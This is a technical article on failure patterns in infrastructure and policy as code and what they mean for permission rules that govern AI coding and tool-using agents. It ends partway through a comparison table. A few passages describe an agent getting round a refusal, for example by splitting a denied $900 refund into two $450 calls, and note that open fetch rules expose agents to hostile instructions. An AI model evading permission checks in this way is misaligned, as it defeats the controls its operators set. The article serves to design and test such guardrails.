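# Failure patterns in configuration as code and what they imply for formal AI guardrails

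## How configuration as code works, and how it came to govern AI agents

Configuration as code is the practice of keeping a computer system's settings in version-controlled text files that a program reads and acts on. Infrastructure as code applies this practice to servers, networks and cloud services. An engineer writes down which machines should exist and how they should connect, and a tool builds them. Policy as code applies it to permissions. Someone writes down who may do what, and a program checks each request against those rules. Administrators used to do both jobs by hand, often without recording what they changed or why. Infrastructure as code is about two decades old (the configuration tool Puppet appeared in 2005). More recently, the makers of AI agents have begun to keep their agents' permissions in the same kind of file. These agents are programs in which a language model carries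 out tasks by running commands and calling other software.

### Declared state

With most infrastructure tools, users describe the result they want and the software works out the steps. In *Infrastructure as Code*, a 2025 review, Pahl, Gunduz and colleagues compared nine tools and classed eight as declarative in this sense. With the ninth, Chef, users specify the actions to take.

A declaration for one web server, in simplified notation, could be as short as this:

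```
server "shop" {
  size       = "small"
  open_ports = [443]
}
```

Terraform, one of the eight, handles such a file in three steps, described in *terraform plan command* by its maker, HashiCorp. It reads the current state of whatever already exists, compares that with the file, and proposes the changes that would make the two match. The servers don't change until somebody applies the plan. On the first run there is no server, so the plan is to create one. On the second run the server exists, has the right size and listens on port 443, so Terraform reports that no changes are needed.

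Applying a configuration file is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If *f* is the operation of applying the file and *s* is the state of the system, then *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). A script containing the command "create a server" is not idempotent, because running it twice leaves the company paying for two servers. With an idempotent tool, an engineer can run the file again after a crash without working out how far the last attempt got.

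If an engineer opens port 22 by hand during an emergency, through the cloud provider's web page, the file still lists only port 443. Engineers call this difference between the declared and actual states "drift". Terraform normally reads the actual state before planning, so its next plan will show the difference and propose to close the port. HashiCorp documents an option that skips the reading step to save time, and with that option on, Terraform ignores changes made outside it. A file can therefore be correct, reviewed and approved, and still not describe what is running.

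### How a policy engine decides

A policy describes what may happen, so a program called the policy engine has to check each request against it as the request arrives, whereas a tool can apply a declaration of what should exist once a day. The engine takes in the request, the rules and any other data the rules refer to, and returns a decision. The component that received the request, called the enforcement point, gets the decision from the engine and then lets the request through or stops it. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, separates deciding from enforcing so that the same engine can serve web gateways, build pipelines and container clusters.

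Its documentation uses the example of a small company network in which no server reachable from the internet may offer the unencrypted http protocol. Each server's entry lists its protocols and ports but not whether a port leads to the internet, so the engine has to look up the port, then the network behind it, then whether that network is public. One server breaks the rule, and the engine catches it only because a separate table marks one network as public. If that one value were changed, the server would pass under the same rule.

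Under default deny, a request that matches no rule is refused, so every permission has to come from an explicit rule. In Open Policy Agent, a policy author sets this with `default allow := false`. Without such a line, the result for an unmatched request is "undefined" rather than true or false.

Other requests match several rules that disagree, so the engine needs a method for combining them. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* defines deny-overrides, under which the engine denies a request if any matching rule denies it, however many others permit it. Under last-match-wins, the engine goes through the rules in order and applies the last one that matches. Firewalls typically stop at the first match instead. Other systems give each rule a number and apply the matching rule with the highest number.

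The same rule file can do different things depending on the choice of method. For example, an agent that writes software might have three rules, adapted from an example in OpenCode's *Permissions*, the manual of an open-source coding agent. The first and broadest rule requires a person's approval before any shell command runs. The second allows `git status`, which only displays information. The third denies `git push`, which sends code to a shared server.

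| Method of combination | `git status` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides ask, ask overrides allow | ask | deny |
| Last match wins, broad rule first in the file | allow | deny |
| Last match wins, broad rule last in the file | ask | ask |
| First match wins, broad rule first in the file | ask | ask |
| First match wins, broad rule last in the file | allow | deny |

Under last-match-wins, moving one line can turn a ban on pushing code into a prompt that a tired user may approve. Deny-overrides gives the same result whatever order the rules are in, which makes a file easier to review, but it prevents authors from writing exceptions in the obvious way. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which uses deny-overrides, no allow rule can permit part of what a deny rule blocks.

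### When a rule cannot be evaluated

Default deny applies when the engine runs properly and finds no rule that applies to a request. It doesn't cover breakdowns, in which the engine crashes, the network drops or the data needed for a rule is missing. A system fails open if it lets requests through during a breakdown, and fails closed if it blocks them.

XACML, an access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, distinguishes between cases where no rule applies and cases where evaluation fails. Besides Permit and Deny, its engine can return NotApplicable for the first and Indeterminate for the second. If the engine is unreachable, it returns none of these four results, and the enforcement point has to act without one.

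Gatekeeper applies Open Policy Agent's rules to changes in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, version 3.17 fails open unless an operator changes the setting, so while the checking service is down, the cluster accepts changes that the rules forbid, and a later audit is supposed to find them. Changing one field from `Ignore` to `Fail` makes the cluster fail closed, but it may then also refuse the change that would repair the checker. Because this field is set on the calling side, a cluster can fail open even if its rules deny everything by default.

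### Tool calls as requests

A language model produces text. For an agent to do anything, the model has to write a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and some arguments, and the harness, the software around the model, has to run it. Between the writing and the running there is room for an enforcement point. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a harness design for agents that run on a user's own machine, express the decision as a function:

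*D* : *T* × *A* × Σ × *P* → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here *T* is the set of tools, *A* the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the session and *P* the policy in force. These correspond closely to the inputs of a policy engine, where the tool and its arguments make up the request, the policy supplies the rules, and the session state is the data. The new element is PROMPT, which most products call "ask". It means the harness holds the call and asks a person to decide.

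Each rule in this scheme tests the tool's name, the arguments and the session state, and its outcome applies only if all three tests pass. The harness runs its checks in a fixed order. It first denies calls that a built-in safety check flags, then any writing while the session is read-only, then anything the restrictions for this run forbid. Next it checks the host's own rules and the rules of the chosen mode, and the first matching rule determines the outcome. If nothing matches, the harness asks for confirmation when the tool is marked "requires confirmation" and otherwise allows the call.

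Jin and colleagues call this procedure conservative because malformed calls and unknown tools fail closed. That is partly fair, but the final step allows calls by default, so a known tool that nobody marked and no rule mentions will run. The procedure also differs from ordinary access control in what happens after a refusal. The harness returns a denial message to the model, which can then propose another call, perhaps one that achieves the same end in a way the rules don't cover.

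Several current products keep these rules as configuration. Anthropic lets teams check Claude Code's allow, ask and deny lists into version control alongside their code. OpenAI's agent Codex uses rule files written in a small programming language. An author can attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains. Organisations can impose rules on all their Codex users from one central file, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Google's *Policy engine* describes how the Gemini command-line agent reads rules with numbered priorities, and Docker's *Permissions* describes lists in YAML, a common format for infrastructure files. These products don't all combine their rules in the same way.

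Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has stayed closest to the older practice. Its AgentCore service places an agent's tools behind a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the gateway evaluates every call outside the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for authorisation policies.

Agents also read instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which look similar in a repository but contain prose that the model reads as guidance. If an instruction file says "never refund more than $500", the model becomes less likely to propose a larger refund, but nothing stops the call if it proposes one anyway. If the same limit is a permission rule, the model can still propose a larger refund, but the harness won't run it. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code. Jin and colleagues assume that natural-language instructions are unreliable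 for security, since a web page or a customer's message can contain instructions too. The distinction is a little less clear in Claude Code's auto mode, where a trained classifier reviews actions in place of the user and its judgement is enforced like a rule.

### A refund of $900

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a company tool that pays refunds. Only an employee named John may use it, and only for refunds under $500. The Cedar rule permits a call to the tool when the username is John and `context.input.amount < 500`. Suppose a customer asks for $900, and an agent working under John's login agrees to pay.

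1. The model writes a call to the refund tool with the amount 900.
2. The gateway, which is the enforcement point, intercepts the call before it reaches the payment software and hands it to the engine together with John's identity.
3. The engine looks for a matching `forbid` rule, which would settle the matter at once, and finds none.
4. The engine tests the `permit` rule. The tool matches and the username matches, but 900 is not less than 500, so the rule as a whole does not match.
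5. With no matching rule left, default deny applies. The engine returns DENY, the gateway stops the call, and no money moves.

Cedar rules can only permit or forbid an action. A company that wants a supervisor to review larger refunds would have to build the "ask" outcome outside Cedar, or use a harness that offers all three outcomes.

### Four places where the rule can fail

The refusal depended on the rule's text, the data the rule reads, the engine that evaluates it, and a match between the rule in the file and the rule in force. Any one of these can fail even when the other three are sound.

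The rule on AWS's own page doesn't quite match its stated requirement. The requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule only allows amounts less than 500, so John can't refund exactly $500. This error is on the strict side and would be a minor annoyance for a shop. A more expensive gap is that Cedar evaluates each call separately. After the refusal, the agent could send two calls for $450, both would pass, and the customer would have the $900. The company may have meant to limit only single payments. But if it meant to limit the total one customer can receive, the rule is wrong, and no engine will detect the mistake, because the rule is valid and works as written.

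A rule can fail because of its data even if its text hasn't changed. Suppose the shop expands to Britain and the refund tool starts paying in pounds. A call for 450 still passes, but the shop now pays out more than $500. Data can also be missing. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a rule about a tool parameter never matches a call in which the model omitted that parameter. A ban on a value therefore doesn't block a call that gets the same value by default.

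The engine can fail by going down, as in the outage already described, and if the gateway then fails open, the $900 goes through. An outage tends to get noticed, but an engine can also keep running and misread its rules. Google warns that the Gemini agent's parser misidentifies any tool server with an underscore in its name, and that security rules for such a server can then fail without an error. In a silent failure like this, a rule loads normally but doesn't have the effect its author intended.

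The last place is the one in the port 22 example. A correct $500 rule can sit in the repository, reviewed and approved, while the gateway runs without it. The troubleshooting list in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* includes a policy that has no effect, and the remedy is to check that the engine's connection to the gateway is in ENFORCE mode. Google's documentation of August 2026 warns that rule files in a project's own folder currently do nothing, so a team could commit a ban there and get no protection from it.

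A test call will reveal this kind of failure even though rereading the file won't. The AWS tutorial ends with two test calls, for $500 and $2,000, against a limit of $1,000. The $2,000 call would expose a rule that isn't in force. Neither call would show whether someone had confused "under $1,000" with "$1,000 or less", which would take a test of exactly $1,000.

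## Defects in infrastructure code: the eight-category taxonomy and its replication

The refund example shows where a rule can fail, but not which failures are common. Researchers have been able to count failures in infrastructure code because open-source projects keep a public record of every change, including repairs. Developers save each change as a commit, with a short message explaining it. Researchers can read thousands of these messages and sort the repairs by the kind of mistake they fixed.

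### Eight kinds of defect

Rahman, Farhana and colleagues (2020), in *Gang of Eight*, read 7,808 commits to Puppet scripts in 61 repositories of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They kept the 1,448 whose messages described fixing an error, and added the text of any bug report a message referred to. Two of them then independently sorted the fixes into categories they derived from the messages. One ended up with eight categories and the other with ten, and their agreement measured 0.8 on Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They settled on eight by merging the two extra categories, hard-coded values and network settings, into a broad one called configuration data.

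| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditional | A status check on a database returned 0 whether or not the database had answered. |
| Configuration data | A deployment failed because the setting `host_ip` didn't hold the right address. |
| Dependency | A script listed the wrong package as a requirement, and OpenStack's networking service wouldn't install. |
| Documentation | A comment gave the wrong format for access policies, which could cause errors for anyone who followed it. |
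| Idempotency | Every run of a script added the same text to a file again, when it belonged there once. |
| Security | Scripts wrote passwords into log files. |
| Service | A MySQL database service stopped unexpectedly because it didn't work with the title in the script. |
| Syntax | A variable had the wrong type. |

Earlier researchers had described seven of these categories in ordinary software, and only idempotency is specific to infrastructure code. The password leak affected seven OpenStack projects, and the fix was to add `secret => true` to the line that set the password. Configuration data defects can be just as small. In It Will Never Work in Theory's *Gang of eight* (2021), a short summary of the study for programmers, the reviewer recalls setting a timeout to 07 seconds instead of 70 and spending three days looking for the problem. A syntax check would not catch this mistake, because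 seven seconds is a valid timeout.

Rahman and colleagues also emailed 750 practitioners to ask how far they agreed with the eight categories, and 66 (8.8%) replied. Agreement ranged from 50% for service defects to 79% for idempotency, with configuration data at 73%. The low response rate makes these figures weak. They also measure whether people recognise a category, not how often they run into it. Idempotency had the highest agreement but was the rarest of the eight. One respondent had never met an idempotency defect in Puppet and complained about dependency loops instead.

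To count defects on a larger scale, Rahman and colleagues wrote a program called ACID that classifies commits by the wording of their messages. It splits each message into sentences, reduces words to their stems, identifies which words depend on which, and then applies a rule for each category. For example, one message in the sample began "Update incorrect comment about nova-network status". The word "incorrect" marks a defect, and "comment" is on the list for documentation, so ACID puts the commit in that category. For half of the categories it also examines the changed lines, which helps with vague messages like "Various small fixes". When they ran ACID on about 80,400 commits from 291 repositories, configuration data was the most common defect category.

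*Bugs in Infrastructure as Code* (Rahman, Elder and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported a similar pattern using a different scheme. For that study, 89 raters sorted commits from four organisations into a general set of defect types that dates from 1992. The largest group was "assignment", which covers errors that can be repaired by changing a few lines, including syntax and configuration errors. Assignment errors were more prevalent than in the 26 other software systems used for comparison. In most of the earlier studies the paper cites, errors in algorithms were the most common. The difference makes sense because infrastructure files, like an agent's permission rules, consist largely of values such as addresses, paths and names, and contain few algorithms.

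### The replication on newer tools

Puppet scripts from one open-source community might not be typical. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, therefore repeated the study on projects that use Pulumi, Terraform and AWS's Cloud Development Kit. These tools let developers describe infrastructure in general-purpose languages such as TypeScript and Python. The researchers used keywords to select 6,612 commits from 285 open-source repositories, judged 3,364 of them to be fixes, and classified those by hand.

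The replication arrived at the same eight categories under slightly different names. The researchers knew the original list before they started and acknowledge that this could have influenced them, so the result is less independent than it sounds. They considered new categories for caching, concurrency and type errors, but placed all three inside existing ones.

They then adapted ACID to the new tools and ran it on 541 repositories. Of these, 447 were open source, 63 belonged to VTEX, an e-commerce company, and 31 to Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The first column of figures in the table below gives the repairs they classified by hand. The other columns give the percentage of all infrastructure commits that ACID placed in each category. One commit can belong to several categories.

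| Category | By hand (of 3,364 repairs) | Open source, % | VTEX, % | Nubank, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration data | 895 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Dependency | 613 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Documentation | 407 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Service | 407 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 50 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Syntax | 933 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Security | 158 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Idempotency | 7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
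| Any defect | | 18.1 | 16.1 | 16.4 |

The two companies' private code looks much like the open-source code, and the average share of commits with a defect, 16.8%, is close to the 15.3% in the original study. Configuration data defects are the most common category in all three sets of repositories, and most of them concern network settings. In one project, for example, a developer had to change a port number from 8332 to 9650.

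The classifier and the hand coding often disagree on how common a category is. Oliveira and colleagues, coding by hand, found 50 conditional defects, about 1.5% of the repairs. ACID reported them in 6.0% of open-source commits, which is a third of the commits where it reported any defect. The repositories weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In a check of 2,000 messages, about 30% of ACID's conditional labels and nearly 40% of its documentation labels were wrong. Configuration data ranks first or second by either method, so the finding that it is common is fairly reliable. The order of the other categories depends a good deal on the method.

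### Why security defects look rare

The 0.4 to 0.6% figure for security defects is low partly because it is a share of all commits, most of which don't repair anything. Among the open-source commits where ACID found a defect, about 3.3% had a security defect, and in the hand-coded repairs the share was 4.7%.

The word lists make a bigger difference. In the adapted ACID, the stems "credential", "role", "polic", "token" and "iam" (short for identity and access management) all count towards configuration data, so ACID would not label the message "fix IAM role policy" as a security defect. Credential-related defects make up 30 to 43% of the configuration data category, or roughly 3 to 5% of all commits, which is several times the share labelled as security defects. Many of these are probably harmless to security, since a mistyped username just stops someone logging in. But mistakes in access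 rules matter most for agent permissions, and the taxonomy puts many of them in its largest category, configuration data, without marking them as security defects.

Developers at VTEX and Nubank attributed the low figure for security and idempotency defects to quality controls that stop many of them early. That may well be true of the two companies, but it doesn't explain the equally low figure in open-source projects, which vary widely in how carefully they check changes.

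A larger problem is that both studies find defects through repairs. An error is counted only if somebody noticed it, fixed it, and described the fix in words that a reader or a classifier could recognise. Suppose a set of files contains 100 wrong port numbers and 100 permissions that are too broad. Developers find and fix 90 of the wrong ports, because a wrong port breaks a connection, but only five of the broad permissions, because these don't break anything. A researcher counting repairs would then find 18 configuration errors for every security error, although the files contained equal numbers of both.

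More generally, if two kinds of error occur *n*₁ and *n*₂ times, and developers repair fractions *r*₁ and *r*₂ of them, the ratio in the commit history is (*n*₁*r*₁) / (*n*₂*r*₂). The history alone isn't enough to recover *n*₁ / *n*₂, because it omits the errors that nobody repaired. A larger sample of commits would have the same bias.

Repairs to access rules over-represent rules that are too strict, because employees will complain the same day if they lack a permission but may never notice if they have too many. Researchers can avoid this bias by searching the configuration files directly for suspicious patterns, known as security smells, since this method doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a problem.

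The low figure for idempotency, by contrast, has some independent support. ACID relies on a few word stems and would miss a message such as "fix duplicate lines on second run", but the hand coders found few cases too, only seven. A study of bug reports suggests that this is because idempotency failures usually come from the tool's own code and only occasionally from the file a user writes.

### Bugs that depend on the state of the machine

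For *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program*, Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2024) collected 24,807 closed issues, each linked to a fix, from the public software packages for Puppet, Ansible and Chef. From these they drew 360 bugs at random, 120 for each tool, replacing any issue that wasn't a bug or had too little description. Of the 360, 148 were in declarative programs and 212 were in what they call configuration units, ordinary code that reads a machine's state and changes it. A declarative program is roughly like a rule file, and the configuration units are like the engine and harness that carry out its rules. Configuration units contained 18 of the 23 idempotency bugs in the sample.

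The most common symptom, in 37% of cases, was the failure of an operation outside the tool, such as a shell command or a request to a remote service. In the detailed account by Drosos and colleagues, the program typically stops in an orderly way and prints an error message, although their summary calls these failures abrupt terminations. For example, an Ansible module for switching off a plugin sent the wrong type of web request, and the user got the reply "Method Not Allowed". Another 25% were crashes inside the tool. A simple check of whether the program reported success would catch both kinds, about 61% of all the bugs.

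In a further 27% of the bugs, the program reported success but left the system in the wrong state. One Puppet module installed a Redis database and stored its password in a file with the permission code 0644, which lets every user of the machine read it. The fix changed the code to 0640. Users discovered most bugs in this group when a service broke or misbehaved. A readable password file causes no such symptoms, so the true share of silent failures is probably above 27%. Declarative programs contained 41% of all the bugs but 62% of the bugs in this group.

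Just over half of the bugs (52%) appeared only when the system started in a particular state. For 19% of all bugs, an earlier run of the same code had created that state. For instance, a Chef resource for starting a container worked on the first run, but on the second it wrongly detected a change in the container's image and restarted the container. For the other 33%, the state came from elsewhere. One Ansible module failed only on PostgreSQL databases with a certain extension active, because the name of one of the extension's settings contained a PostgreSQL reserved word. Some bugs (24%) appeared only on certain supported operating systems or versions.

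The median fix changed eight lines, and 72% of fixes touched a single file. Such small fixes are easy to make once somebody knows where to look, but a broken file can look almost exactly like a working one, as in the Redis case, where the two differed by one digit.

Drosos and colleagues concluded that existing tests had missed at least 247 of the 360 bugs. In 156 cases, the developers improved their tests along with the fix, which suggests that the old tests hadn't been enough. For 54 other bugs, from projects that had relevant tests, the researchers restored the code to its state just before the fix and ran the tests, which passed every time despite the bug. On average, the tests exercised half of the code. The rest of the 247 bugs came from projects with no relevant tests.

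### What a test of the rule file can catch

A team that keeps its agent's rules in a file can test the file in isolation by feeding it made-up tool calls and checking its decisions against the ones the team wants. Drosos and colleagues found that 67% of the bugs in declarative programs did not depend on the state of the system, and the right input alone could trigger them, whereas 65% of the bugs in configuration units depended on that state. A rule file resembles the declarative programs, so well-chosen calls, such as a refund for exactly the maximum allowed, should expose many of its mistakes.

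An isolated test leaves out everything around the file. A harness may also consider the session state, so a tester who varies only the tool and the arguments will miss any fault that needs a particular state, such as a customer who has already received a refund. The test can also miss faults that depend on the real machine. A rule may forbid writing to one folder while a link in a permitted folder leads to it. To catch this, the tester has to use a machine where such a link exists and send the call through the harness that will run in production.

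Because some of the bugs reported success, a test should check that the engine returned DENY and also that no money moved and no file changed. A harness can run the call despite the denial.

We don't know how often agent rules fail in these ways. The percentages come from tools that configure machines, and Drosos and colleagues caution that some of their findings may not hold even for Terraform, which is much more similar to Puppet than a permission system is. The case for testing rules under several starting conditions is therefore based on the mechanism, because a decision that depends on state can go wrong in some states and not in others.

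### Faults in the software that connects agents to tools

Some direct evidence comes from agent software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for querying a database. The host is the application, such as a coding agent, that connects to the server and uses its tools.

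*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) started from 8,304 closed issues in 279 repositories that contain MCP servers. The researchers used a language model to pick out the bug reports, then removed duplicates and other unusable reports, which left 3,282. Most of these had nothing to do with MCP itself, so the researchers grouped the reports by topic and searched for the term "mcp". This yielded 407 relevant issues, which they labelled by hand. They set aside 24 whose cause they couldn't determine and gave some of the others more than one label, for a total of 419 labels.

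Three categories cover 88% of the labels. About 32% of the labels fall under server/tool configuration and 29% under server/host configuration. Another 27% fall under server setting, which concerns the server's own installation and environment. Documentation and general programming errors make up the rest. Configuration appears to dominate even more than it does in infrastructure code.

Much of that dominance comes from the naming. Taraghi and colleagues sorted faults by where they arise or where they have to be fixed, whereas Rahman and colleagues sorted them by the kind of mistake. The server/tool category therefore includes 63 faults in calling and running tools, among them slow algorithms and badly built database queries. The server/host category includes 17 faults involving the language model, such as invented commands and file paths. By a rough count, about 60 labels, or 14%, fall in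 subcategories that clearly concern wrong or missing settings. In the hand-coded part of the 2025 replication, configuration data accounted for 27% of the repairs. Wrong settings are thus a regular source of faults in MCP software too, but a smaller one than the category names suggest.

The two taxonomies partly overlap. Both have a category for documentation, and both include faults caused by wrong addresses, wrong file paths and missing packages. Dependency faults make up 16% of the MCP labels, split across three categories by whether the server, a tool or the host lacks the package. The MCP taxonomy has no category for idempotency, and the infrastructure taxonomy has no equivalent of a model inventing a command. Because the two taxonomies sort faults by such different principles, comparing their percentages means little.

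Many of the MCP faults cause obvious failures. For example, some servers print log messages into the channel that carries the protocol, and the connection breaks when the host tries to read them as protocol messages. The sample also has faults that are harder to notice, including five where a tool recorded an operation as successful although it hadn't had the intended effect.

Permission faults are scarce here too, with 11 labels for tool authorisation and 8 for tool authentication, together 4.5% of the total. The authorisation faults include tools that lacked a permission they needed and tools that acted outside their permitted scope, but Taraghi and colleagues don't count the two separately. Their data again cover only problems that somebody noticed, reported and closed, so they probably under-represent tools with too much access.

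They also surveyed 41 practitioners. About 67% of those who answered had run into faults in handling a tool's response, and 21% into faults in tool authorisation. Asked about severity, 25% rated authorisation faults as critical, while 17% said the same of response-handling faults. A survey can pick up faults that never became public issues, but not those that practitioners never noticed.

The sample also includes only servers built with MCP's Python SDK. A coding agent's permission rules belong to the host, so mistakes in them would rarely appear in the servers' issue lists, however common they are.

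## Security smells: hard-coded secrets, default administrators and disputed warnings

A security smell is a recurring pattern that may indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into a script. Searching for smells can find insecure settings that nobody has noticed, which a count of repairs would miss.

### Nine patterns

*The Seven Sins* (Rahman, Parnin and Williams, 2019) identified seven smells in 1,726 Puppet scripts. A single rater collected snippets that looked insecure and grouped similar ones. A group counted as a smell only if it matched an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues then wrote SLIC, a program that searches scripts for the seven patterns without running them. SLIC reported 21,201 occurrences in 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. One hard-coded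 secret stayed in its script for 98 months, and the median lifetime was 20 months.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts*, repeated the exercise with 1,956 scripts for two other tools. Working separately, one rater found four kinds of smell in the Ansible scripts and the other found six; in the Chef scripts they found seven and nine. After discussion they settled on six for Ansible and eight for Chef. Downloading files without an integrity check and writing a case statement with no default were new. A second program, SLAC, then searched 50,323 scripts from 813 repositories and reported 46,600 occurrences of the smells.

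| Smell | Pattern | Ansible | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | A username, password or private key in the script | 15,131 | 15,363 |
| Use of HTTP without TLS | An unencrypted web address | 1,018 | 5,224 |
| Suspicious comment | A comment such as "TODO" or "FIXME" | 1,559 | 3,190 |
| No integrity check (new) | A download that nothing verifies | 208 | 2,381 |
| Missing default in case statement (new) | No instruction for unexpected values | – | 1,021 |
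| Unrestricted IP address | A service open to every network | 136 | 610 |
| Administrator by default | A default user with full privileges | – | 362 |
| Empty password | A password of length zero | 301 | – |
| Weak cryptography | MD5 or SHA-1 | – | 96 |

A dash means the raters hadn't found the smell in their sample, so SLAC didn't look for it. The smell may still occur, and later inspectors found default administrators in Ansible scripts.

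Hard-coded secrets account for 65% of the occurrences, but in the Ansible scripts 37% of these "secrets" were usernames and only 7% were passwords. Across the datasets for all three tools, the share of scripts with at least one smell ranged from 20.5% to 32.9%. *Security Smells in Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2025) criticises the original list for covering only Puppet and for relying entirely on manual reading. The replication partly addresses the first criticism, but it didn't cover Terraform, which is now far more widely used than Puppet.

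### Three smells and their counterparts in a permission file

The Puppet lines below come from *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022). The right-hand column is an analogy in an invented notation. None of the smell studies examined agents' permission files.

| Smell | Puppet code | Counterpart in a permission file (analogy) |
|---|---|---|
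| Administrator by default | `$user = "admin"` | `default: allow` |
| Hard-coded secret | `$password = "!TQ23Rg"` | `allow: shell("deploy --token 8f3kQ2")` |
| Unrestricted network address | `$bind_host = "0.0.0.0"` | `allow: fetch("*")` |

An intruder who takes over a service running as an administrator gains the administrator's powers. Similarly, `default: allow` gives an agent every tool that nobody thought to restrict. Both settings violate the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs. They differ in that the Puppet line sets which account the service runs as, while the agent's line sets a rule for which tools it may use. An agent can also run under an administrator's login without any record of this in its permission file.

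The analogy is closest for secrets, because in both cases anyone who can read the repository can read the token. A token could get into a permission file without anyone typing it there. If a user approves a command and the harness saves the full command as an allow rule, any token in it is saved too, and goes into version control with the file.

The two network smells affect traffic in opposite directions. A server bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts incoming connections from any network that can reach it. The rule `fetch("*")` allows outgoing requests to any address, so the agent can read any web page, including one with hostile instructions, and can send data anywhere.

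### Why owners reject the warnings

The detectors work by matching names and values. SLAC's rule for a hard-coded secret in an Ansible file is

isKey(*k*) ∧ length(*k*.value) > 0 ∧ (isUser(*k*) ∨ isPassword(*k*) ∨ isPrivateKey(*k*))

The rule fires if the setting *k* has a non-empty value and a name that either contains a string such as "user" or "pwd" or resembles the name of a private key. It doesn't test whether the value is secret, so `db_user: "guest"` triggers a warning.

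Other rules produce similar false positives. SLIC reported the setting `md5checksum` as weak encryption, though it only held a file's checksum. It also reported an unrestricted address in descriptive text that mentioned 0.0.0.0. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) note in *GENSIAC* that a newer detector, GLITCH, can flag the number 000000000 as the address 0.0.0.0. This is probably because a full stop in a search pattern matches any character, which someone writing permission rules could overlook just as easily.

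A detector's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The original study put SLIC's precision at 99%, a figure that Reis and colleagues say was based on 58 warnings. They ran SLIC on 34,574 Puppet scripts from 1,419 GitHub repositories and got 31,990 warnings. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 250 warnings, drawn in proportion to how common each smell was, and accepted 64% as correct. In a second sample, with 36 warnings for each smell, they accepted 55%.

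They then reported warnings to the owners of a different set of Puppet projects. The owners replied clearly about 298 warnings and accepted 83 of them (28%). Of 73 warnings about unencrypted HTTP, the owners accepted one.

Owners had accepted a much larger share of the warnings they answered in the earlier studies. They accepted 148 of 212 in the Seven Sins study and 65 of 94 in the replication, about 70% each time. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers reported the warnings. The earlier researchers filed one report per warning, while Reis and colleagues bundled about nine into each, so a single reply of "All false positives" could reject the whole bundle. Most owners never replied to any of these reports, and those who did may not be typical.

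The 99% and the 28% also measure different things. A warning can match the definition of a smell and still not be worth fixing. Some owners pointed out that a reported password appeared only in a test, or that the software's public manual listed the "secret" account name. Owners know things about their systems that a detector can't read from the script. But an owner who wrote the insecure line isn't a neutral judge of it. One developer who received a warning about an unencrypted download admitted to having been "a bit sloppy", since an encrypted address was available.

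Reis and colleagues used the owners' objections to build a new detector, InfraSecure. It ignores a list of publicly known account names, lets each team list web addresses it trusts, and has a separate check for usernames that a team can switch off. After two rounds of feedback in a study with 131 practitioners, its precision reached 83%. However, on the two samples that the researchers had judged themselves, the first version missed 20 of SLIC's 298 correct warnings.

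### Whether inspectors agree on what a smell is

Saavedra, Gonçalves and colleagues built GLITCH so that one rule could cover several tools. It translates each script into a common format and searches the result for smells. They report higher precision and recall (the share of real smells that a detector finds) than earlier detectors.

Measuring recall requires scripts in which somebody has already found all the smells. Three inspectors read each of the 241 scripts in GLITCH's test set line by line. A smell counted if at least two of them marked the same type on the same line.

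*Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?* (Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the individual votes and reports that 46.3% of 378 smells had at least one dissenting vote. The experts were graduate students with one to two years of specialised experience. No single expert or type of smell accounted for most of the disagreement.

The 378 probably include clean scripts as well as smells. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) counts 214 smells and 164 clean scripts in the same test set, which add up to 378, and the totals also match for each of the three tools. If so, the 46.3% mixes disputes over smells with disputes over clean scripts, and the true rate for smells could be higher. In the Ansible scripts, 28 dissenting votes concerned particular smells, and *IntelliSA* counts only 44 smells in those scripts.

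Some of this is oversight and some is real ambiguity. In one Puppet script, two of the three inspectors failed to mark a plainly unencrypted web address. The students who helped to test SLAC found only 7 of the 24 smells that ended up in the first Ansible test set. By contrast, the two researchers who judged SLIC's warnings for Reis and colleagues agreed on 482 of 502. People seem to agree much more about a line already pointed out to them than about which lines deserve attention, though these two researchers may also have agreed partly because they were colleagues on the same project.

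Warnings are ambiguous where the definitions of smells overlap. A script that sets the username to "root" names an administrator and also hard-codes a username, which is on the list of secrets. GLITCH raises both warnings, but usually only the administrator warning is correct according to the test set. Masoumzadeh and colleagues found that at least one of three inspectors had marked some kind of smell at the location of 46.4% of GLITCH's false alarms. At the other 53.6%, all three agreed that nothing was wrong.

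Mei and Fu compared several detectors on this test set. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Detector | Puppet | Ansible | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC (Puppet) or SLAC (Ansible, Chef) | 28 / 51 | 47 / 55 | 37 / 39 |
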